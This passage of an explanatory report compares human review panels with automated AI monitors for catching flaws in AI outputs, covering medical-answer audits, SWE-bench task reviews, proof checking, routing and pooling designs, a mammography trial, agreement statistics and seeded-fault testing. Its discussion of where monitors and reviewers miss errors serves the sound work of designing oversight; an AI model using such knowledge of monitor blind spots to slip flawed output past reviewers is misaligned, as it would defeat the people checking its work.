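To find out who was right, Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication. Most were sections on which the annotators disagreed or which only GPT-5 had flagged. Medical experts found errors in 692 of them, and a separate group of fact-checkers found errors in 596. The researchers combined each group's verdicts with the sections on which everyone had already agreed, which gave them two sets of reference labels. These were the results:

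| | Errors found, by the medical experts' labels | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' labels | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 20% | 75–87% |
| GPT-5, the run used to choose sections | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 81–82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% | 65% | 81–83% |

The figures for GPT-5's original run overstate its performance, because that run helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Suppose a set of answers contains 200 errors. The annotators find 80 and the model finds 100, including 40 that the annotators also found. Adjudicators who see only flagged sections can confirm at most 140 errors, so the model appears to have found 71% of the errors when it found 50%. The annotators' combined score rises in the same proportion, from 40% to 57%, because their flags also went to adjudication.

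The new runs remove this advantage for the models but not for the annotators. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 and Gemini nine times each and scored them against the existing labels. If a new run found an error that nobody had flagged before, that counted as a false alarm. Although the test was hard for the models, even Gemini found almost three times the share of labeled errors that one annotator did.

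However, this comparison is with individuals, and a panel could do better. If annotators who each catch 21% of errors miss them independently, a panel that acts on any single flag would catch 51% with three members and 69% with five. The five-person panel would catch about as many as one run of GPT-5. Requiring a majority of three would catch only 11%. Most of the annotators' flags were right, so acting on a single flag would be much better here. But some errors are harder to notice than others, so the real gain from adding people would probably be smaller.

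Among the annotators, medical professionals found the smallest share of the errors, 11% to 12%, compared with 22% to 23% for students and 35% to 37% for AI researchers. The groups judged different sections, which may explain part of the difference. The medical professionals probably also did worse because they could rely on memory, while students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for every answer.

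Some of the annotators' misses may not have been mistakes. Their instructions didn't require them to verify references, but the adjudicators could count a false reference as an error. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had a comment about citations. The adjudicators also read the comments by the annotators and GPT-5 before giving their final verdict, and 20% of the medical experts' judgments became "error" only at that point. A persuasive but mistaken comment could have misled them. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

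These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they seem unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Cecil and Freedman also checked part of MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers with error labels from experts. They sent new medical experts 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but that carried no error label, and the new experts confirmed errors in 51. The new experts also reviewed 59 sections where the original experts had marked an error and GPT-5 had not, and they confirmed errors in 32.

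If Cecil and Freedman had skipped adjudication and used only the sections on which all annotators agreed, GPT-5 would have found five of the six unanimous errors, but just 2% of its flags would have counted as correct. A team that tests a monitor against its own reviewers' labels can therefore reject a useful monitor, because it counts any errors the reviewers missed as false alarms.

### Three engineers approve a benchmark

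SWE-bench is a widely used test of coding ability. Each task gives a model a description of a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests cover three separate problems, but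 the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one reason a model would fail. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the tasks the original panels approved would be flawed.

Three good engineers missed these flaws, which were easy to overlook. A test that checks for a particular function name looks fine next to the solution that uses the name. To see the problem, a reviewer has to imagine another correct solution. By 2026, models had produced many attempts at each task, so reviewers no longer had to imagine one. The larger panels and second check probably helped too. At the running example's catch rate, the chance that at least one independent reviewer notices a flaw rises from 78% with three reviewers to 95% with six.

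This was a loss for the 2024 panels, but no automated monitor had beaten them at the same job. Software narrowed the search, and people then decided which tasks were flawed. A model solving a task is also weak evidence that the task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that was not in the task description. The model had apparently seen the answer in training.

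### Five engineers against a team of agents

In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it later withdrew that advice after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which is a closer contest between people and software. An automated filter first picked out 286 tasks that looked broken. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis.

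The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and the agents and researcher marked 200. The two groups differed most on tests that were too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. A missing test is an omission, and the AI systems that Litvak tested also had trouble with omissions.

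But the engineers' higher count doesn't necessarily mean a higher catch rate, because there was no independent set of right answers to check it against. Some of their extra findings could be false alarms. Software had already flagged the tasks they reviewed as suspicious, and the luggage experiments showed that people who expect problems often report them more readily. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks.

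The engineers also did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If the filter overlooked a type of flaw, neither the engineers nor the agents had a chance to find it. The audit suggests that five trained engineers can find problems that a team of agents misses, but it tested this only on tasks that software had selected. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken lies between the two counts.

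### When a program can check the proof

Once a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof, a panel has nothing useful to add about whether the steps are valid. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and basic assumptions by fixed rules. Someone first has to write the theorem and proof in the checker's formal language, and people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

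A formal statement can differ from what its author intended in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programming, but a theorem about differences or ratios may then mean something its author didn't intend. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, you can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. If a long list of conditions contains a contradiction, the checker will accept a proof of almost any conclusion.

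On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). Readers have to check the arguments in the other roughly 400 themselves. Assigning three referees to each would require about 1,200 reviews.

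A proof checker would reject a formal proof in which a wrong sign made a step invalid, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that already contained the wrong sign. The three withdrawals are a minimum count of the flawed papers, because some errors take readers longer than a day to find.

A proof checker can greatly reduce what a panel has to review. Suppose 1,000 formal proofs pass the checker, but 20 prove something other than the intended theorem. Reviewers can ignore the proofs and compare only the formal statements and definitions with the original claims. Five independent reviewers like those in the running example would again find 18.4 of the 20 if the panel acted on any flag. The 222 false alarms would matter less here, because a mathematician could settle many of them by looking up a definition.

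The flaws in the coding benchmarks are similar. A computer can determine with certainty whether a program passes its tests, but OpenAI's engineers had to compare the tests with the requirements in the description.

### Conditions that favor a panel

The number of clues in each item seems to explain much of the difference between the article study and the medical one. Signs of AI writing run through a whole article, so a reader who overlooks an odd name may still notice a stiff quotation. A wrong medical claim may appear only once, in a sentence that looks like all the others, and noticing it may require looking something up. Language models can check the fortieth section as thoroughly as the first and draw on a wide range of medical facts. A panel has the best chance of catching such errors if each member checks a source and a single flag triggers a closer look.

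A panel also does better if its organizer can choose members by how well they perform on tests. Russell and colleagues could test candidates easily because they could produce as many articles with known authors as they needed. Few teams have a comparable supply of medical answers whose errors are all known. Teams without one may choose members by qualifications instead, but qualifications did not predict success among Cecil and Freedman's annotators.

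A panel has an advantage over software that has not been updated for a change, provided that the panel's members rely on different clues. A detector's maker can remove that advantage by retraining the detector. *SnapJudge* added 269 passages by GPT-6 and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to its detectors' training data, enlarging it by about 1.5%, and the detection rate for GPT-6's proofs rose from 27% to 65%. A panel's advantage is likely to last longer on questions about what someone wanted, such as whether a test covers the whole request, unless the request is precise enough for a program to check.

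Even when a panel is more accurate, it may be too expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so five verdicts on 1,000 articles would cost $10,000. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents of similar length at $376 with Pangram and $27 with one of OpenAI's models. The higher price may be reasonable when a school is about to accuse a student of cheating, but not when it is screening every essay it receives.

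## How can a panel and an automated monitor be combined?

A human reviewer who is less accurate than the monitor is still useful if they are right on some of the items the monitor gets wrong. Suppose the monitor catches 14 of the 20 flawed outputs in the running example and a reviewer catches 8. If the monitor also caught all 8 of those, the reviewer adds nothing. If the two err independently, the reviewer will catch 40% of the monitor's six misses on average, or 2.4 more flaws. A reviewer who is especially good at spotting the kinds of flaws the monitor misses could catch all six.

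### When only one of them is right

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much combining human and AI judgments could help. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them about safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the three-person answer was right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

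A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer when either side had it, would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. In general, choosing between two judges can improve on the better one by at most the share of cases that only the weaker one gets right. The 12.7% is probably higher than a team would see in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which their screening models scored below 70%.

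No real system always picks the right answer when the panel and the monitor disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves that a combination can beat both of its members only if it settles their disagreements in favor of whichever one is right. Taking the people's answer on a random half of Shi and colleagues' items would give 63.9% accuracy, lower than Sonnet alone.

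People's errors seem to differ from models' errors more than models' errors differ from each other. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and a Gemini model. The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four models tried to spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

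But a low correlation isn't enough by itself. Someone who tosses a coin has an error correlation of zero with every model and contributes nothing. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) works out how low the correlation must be before any method based on the two judges' confidence can beat the better judge. For two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.4 is low enough and 0.8 probably isn't. More accurate judges need a lower correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people helped only a little.

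### Three ways to divide the work

A team can combine a panel and a monitor in three main ways. It can route items, accepting the monitor's verdict when the monitor's confidence is high and sending the rest to people. It can pool votes, counting the monitor as one more member of the panel. Or it can use the monitor to flag possible errors for people to confirm or reject.

The table below compares these designs on the running example. The monitor has the same rates as the specialist described earlier, catching 70% of flaws and wrongly flagging 2% of sound outputs, and its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. In the routing design, the monitor's confidence is low on 100 outputs, which include three of the flaws it catches, three of the six it misses and 15 of its 20 false alarms. A panel of five reviews those 100 and flags an output if at least two members flag it. People who examine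 a candidate error judge it correctly 90% of the time.

| Design | Human readings | Flawed outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0 | 14.0 | 20 |
| Routing 100 outputs to a panel of five | 500 | 15.0 | 7 |
| Pooling with two reviewers, two votes needed | 2,000 | 9.9 | 4 |
| Pooling, monitor or both reviewers | 2,000 | 15.0 | 22 |
| Candidates from the monitor | 34 | 12.6 | 2 |
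| Candidates from the monitor and one reviewer | 1,084 | 14.8 | 7 |

Giving the monitor and each reviewer an equal vote works badly because most reviewers miss most flaws and outvote the monitor when it finds one. Having people check the monitor's candidate flaws takes very little effort and removes most false alarms, but it can't catch flaws the monitor missed unless someone else also looks for candidates.

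Routing looks good here because half of the monitor's misses are among its low-confidence outputs. If its confidence had been high on all six misses, the panel would have reviewed only three flaws, all of which the monitor had already caught. The panel would have passed about one of them, and the number of flaws caught would have fallen from 14 to 13. Routing's value therefore depends on whether the monitor's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong.

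### Routing facts to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on each sentence to supply the reference labels.

The monitor was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The monitor's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. The human raters were 475 people recruited online, who checked the sentences without AI help. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings.

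Single raters were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix puts it at 84.7%), and the model 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdict on those 280 sentences and the model's on the rest:

| | Sentences | Right with the model alone | Right with routing |
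|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Confidence of 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain is about 31 sentences, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences, so the figure slightly overstates the gain, although a range of other thresholds also beat the model alone.

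In the same table, 125 of the model's 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Routing leaves those errors in place, so even perfect raters on the 280 sentences below it would have raised total accuracy to only 93.5%. This is a serious weakness for catching subtle failures, because an error that looks right to a person may well get a high confidence score from the monitor too.

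A second monitor may not catch such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 12 items that one judging model had confidently gotten wrong on a dataset and gave them to three other models. Of their 36 verdicts, 33 repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 18 expected if the models' errors were independent. People might catch some of these errors if they were also sent a random sample of the high-confidence items.

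### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the model could help the raters on the low-confidence sentences, where it was less accurate than they were. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the model's work.

The only form of help that clearly improved accuracy was showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. When the model's verdict was right, seeing the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the evidence did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%).

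Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the model was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the model was wrong. They had copied many of its mistakes, and promising raters double pay for accurate work didn't stop this. Another group saw the model argue for both answers and did no better than people without help.

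With new majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence, routing reached 91.3% on the full set, up from 89.3%. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because many of these raters had taken part before. A later round supports that explanation. By then, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, lowered individuals' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

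A team could reasonably start by showing new reviewers the monitor's evidence but not its verdict, then test from time to time whether the evidence still helps. Jain and colleagues also found that every form of help slowed raters down.

### Routing on other tasks

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues, which Jain also led, is less encouraging. They tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and type of help, across eight datasets. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate. Routing raised accuracy above that level in some combinations and lowered it in others.

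The confidence measures seem to have been too weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%. Shi and colleagues also fitted each rule to several kinds of task at once, whereas the DeepMind study had a single task and a monitor built for it. It's probably safest to assume that routing won't work on a new task until a test on items with known answers shows that it does.

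Their results on assistance agree with the earlier ones. In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale. In another, the model split the task into parts and usually filled in the answers for the rater to review. Without help, raters were right on about 36% of the items that the model got wrong. With help, this fell to 21% and 22% in the two conditions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters got more of the other items right. The comparisons were not randomized, but they suggest that a team that measures only its reviewers' average accuracy could miss a drop in how many of the model's errors they correct, which is the main reason to have reviewers.

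### Pooling the votes

Pooling avoids this problem because people judge before they see anything from the monitor. *The hybrid confirmation tree* tests a version that needs fewer human judgments. A person and a machine each judge an item separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the earlier verdicts. This gives the same result as a majority vote among all three, but it needs the second person only when that vote could change the outcome.

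If each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, and all err independently, the final answer is right with probability

p × m + p² × (1 − m) + p × (1 − p) × m.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time, the combination is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The combination needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per item, while the majority vote needs 2.42 if the third person votes only to break ties. If the machine is right 90% of the time, however, the combination is right only 86.8% of the time, so the machine would do better alone.

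Results on real data were similar. Across six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasts and criminal rearrest, the method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat groups of 15 people. But it was never more accurate than the machine alone, so its appeal in these cases is that a person approves every decision.

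For rare flaws, the method has the same weakness as any majority vote. In the running example it would catch 9.9 flaws, the same number as the equal-vote pool in the table, though with about 1,077 readings instead of 2,000. A team can correct for this weakness by making the monitor flag more readily. If the monitor flagged everything, a flag from either person would be enough for a majority.

### Pooled diagnoses

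The best results for pooling come from medicine, on questions with many possible answers. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practice diagnosis. They showed that the pooled diagnoses of as few as two physicians were more accurate than those of individual physicians. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from the same platform and added five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

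Each physician and model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Each source's points were multiplied by a weight for its accuracy. If a physician and a model have equal weights, and the model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second while the physician lists only the clot, the clot wins by 1.5 points to 1.

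Groups that combined physicians and models beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician to a model still improved its results. Each model's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved a group slightly.

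Combining diagnoses from physicians and models worked partly because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so correct answers gained more support. Two models were more likely to share a wrong diagnosis. A panel that only flags or passes outputs doesn't get this benefit, because any two members who are wrong about an output have given the same answer. Asking reviewers to name the error might recover some of the benefit, since false alarms about different sentences would no longer count as agreement.

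The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. An expert panel selected the cases, partly for their teaching value, so they were probably harder than ordinary cases. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics.

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked people and models whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. Both found the task difficult. Individual people were right 55% of the time and their majority 61%, while individual models were right 61% of the time and their majority 65%. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, and averaging them sometimes strengthened a shared bias. When people were averaged with randomly chosen models, the accuracy of small mixed groups fell between that of all-human and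 all-model groups. When the models were chosen for their scores on a general knowledge test, mixed groups beat the models alone, but they stopped improving beyond about four members. A small panel may therefore get most of the benefit of simple averaging.

Giving a physician a model to consult differs from pooling their separate answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access seem to have relied on it too little. A pooling rule can weight each source by its record, instead of leaving the choice to someone who may trust the model too much or too little.

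### Letting the monitor propose errors

The third design suits work where finding a possible error is hard but checking it is fairly easy. The study of medical chatbot answers and the SWE-Bench Pro audit both used versions of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of what monitors can propose, using peer review. The researchers collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate points from these reviews.

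The AI reviewers' points were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' correct points were more often significant. Of GPT-5.2's points, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's.

About 26% of the AI points matched nothing raised by a human reviewer. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed all three tests. The three AI reviewers together raised about 13 points per paper, so an editor would get roughly one or two new points that passed, along with about two incorrect ones. An editor could probably handle that many, especially as some mistakes are easy to check. For example, an AI reviewer criticized a paper on air pollution for ignoring a known bias in its data, and an expert rejected the criticism by pointing to the lines where the paper corrected for it.

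The AI reviewers also did checks that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found an ambiguity. The expert who assessed this point was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

### What low overlap proves

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the reviewers repeated each other. They paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper, and counted the pairs that made the same criticism of the same thing. Two AI reviewers matched on 21% of pairs, two people on 3%, and a person and an AI on 5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should supplement human panels, not replace them.

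The 21% and 3% figures overstate the difference in overlap, because this measure depends on the length of the reviews. Human reviews contained about nine points. Two identical nine-point reviews have 81 pairs, of which only nine match, so the highest possible score is about 11%. AI reviews were limited to five points and contained about four, which gives a maximum of 25%. Relative to those limits, the AI reviewers' overlap was about three times as high as the human reviewers', rather than seven. The five-point limit may also have increased the AI reviewers' overlap, since each model presumably chose the most serious problems it found.

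A more direct measure is the share of one human reviewer's points that another reviewer also raised. A second human raised 26% of them, one AI reviewer raised 27%, and all three AI reviewers together raised 46%. A second reviewer of either kind therefore adds many points that the first did not mention.

But low overlap doesn't prove that two reviewers have different blind spots. If a paper had 100 points worth raising, and two reviewers could each see all of them but wrote down nine at random, they would share fewer than one point on average. If the paper also had a fatal error that neither could see, their low overlap wouldn't reveal it. A reviewer may also notice a problem and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. To find out whether people and models have different blind spots, researchers would have to ask both about the same specific errors, as Shi and colleagues did with their shared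 items.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast cancer screening has used a panel of two for years. *The hybrid confirmation tree* notes that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could decide when the second reader was needed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

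The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. This is a form of routing, but it determined only the size of the panel, and at least one person read every examination.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
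| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had a higher catch rate without more false alarms. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, in the trade publication AuntMinnie, reports that the workload of reading scans fell by 44%. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which appear between screenings and were slightly rarer with AI.) If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from two per examination to about 1.1, so only about one examination in eight had a second reader.

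This trial provides much stronger evidence than any of the laboratory studies because it involved real patients in everyday screening, where cancer is rare. It doesn't show which part of the system helped. The radiologists may have found more cancers because the AI pointed to suspicious areas, because the second reader concentrated on the riskiest examinations, or both. The trial also had no group whose scans only the AI read, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

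The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, although the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse. The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. The reported figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers that treatment could stop early, while others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to show how many were of each kind.

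## How can one tell how much a panel is missing?

Cancer screening programs can partly check how many tumors they miss, because many tumors that radiologists overlook later cause symptoms. But a flaw that a panel overlooks in an AI output may never be discovered, and the panel's own votes can't reveal it. To estimate how many flaws the panel misses, a team needs either evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how its members err.

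### What agreement statistics measure

Teams often report how well their reviewers agree, partly because this requires no reference labels. Two reviewers like those in the running example would give the same verdict on about 90% of the 1,000 outputs if their errors were independent. But each flags only 57 outputs, so they would agree on 89% even if each picked 57 at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on automated testing of language models, gives the formula as

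κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at their usual rate regardless of the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and people usually call anything above 0.8 strong. In the running example, Pₒ is 0.8973 and Pₑ is 0.057² + 0.943², or 0.8925, so kappa is only 0.04.

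Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle more than two reviewers, missing judgments and graded scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. For the two reviewers here, alpha is also 0.04.

Both statistics depend heavily on how common flaws are. If half of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, the same reviewers, with the same skill, would agree on only 71% of them, but their kappa would rise to 0.18. Real data show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of labels in which fewer than 14% were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, yet alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts, changing one label could move alpha a lot.

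Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. But AC1 can be misleadingly high when flaws are rare. The two reviewers in the running example would get an AC1 of 0.88, although each misses 60% of the flaws.

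A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models agreed on most answers in one category because they nearly always said "false", but kappa was low because they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. The reviewers here also disagree about which outputs to flag, since of the 57 that one flags, the other flags only about six. It's probably clearest to report those counts alongside whatever coefficient readers expect.

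None of these statistics measures accuracy, though. If half of the 20 flaws become invisible, as in the earlier example, kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.10, while the number of flaws an any-of-five panel catches falls from 18.4 to 10. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this for AI agents that all see an item through the same limited representation. No statistic calculated from their verdicts can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents there are.

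Agreement can rise while decisions get worse. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates how reviewers change their scores after authors reply, without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. In the 2025 version, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies contain information, so real discussion may do better. The model also defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, so it can't detect a mistake they all make.

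### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure misses is to plant known faults among the real outputs and count how many the panel catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, using a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how such a system must work. Nothing may warn screeners that a false threat is coming. Afterwards, a message tells them whether they caught it. They also get a message if they respond when the system has projected nothing. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. At many airports, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a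 test before they return to work.

A review team could copy most of this. The immediate message is especially useful because it lets the team remove the planted error before anyone relies on the output. If all five reviewers judge the seeded outputs separately, the team can also measure the panel's catch rate under any flagging threshold, without assuming that the reviewers err independently.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes similar tests for people who oversee AI in software security. An organization would track over time what share of seeded faults each reviewer catches without help. It would also compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong, because someone who never overrules a fallible system probably isn't checking it. The design is plausible, but Ghanem presents no new data, so it still needs a trial.

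Seeding faults changes the reviewing it is meant to measure. Adding 60 seeded faults to the running example's 1,000 outputs would raise the share with flaws from 2% to 7.5%, and the luggage experiments suggest that reviewers would miss a smaller share of the flaws as a result. Airports want this effect, so they keep the projections running to sustain it. A team that seeds faults for one week a year will measure only how alert its reviewers are that week.

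### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a panel catches all 60 seeded faults. A panel with a true miss rate of 5% would still do this about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). By the usual 95% standard, the panel's true miss rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 5%.

If a panel catches all n seeded faults, its highest plausible miss rate is about 3 ÷ n, by the rule of three. A panel with miss rate m catches all n faults with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nm) when m is small and equals 0.05 when nm is about 3. Showing that a panel misses no more than 1% of faults would take 300 seeded faults with no misses.

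The rule treats each fault as a separate test. If the 60 faults were ten near-copies of each of six errors, catching them all would be closer to passing six tests than 60, and a miss rate of almost 40% would still be plausible. Imperfect scores are also uncertain. If a reviewer catches 24 of 60 faults, the measured catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 29% to 53%.

### Are planted errors too easy?

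The main objection to seeded faults is that they may be easier to notice than natural ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the object was in an odd position or because no attacker would put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats on average, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch.

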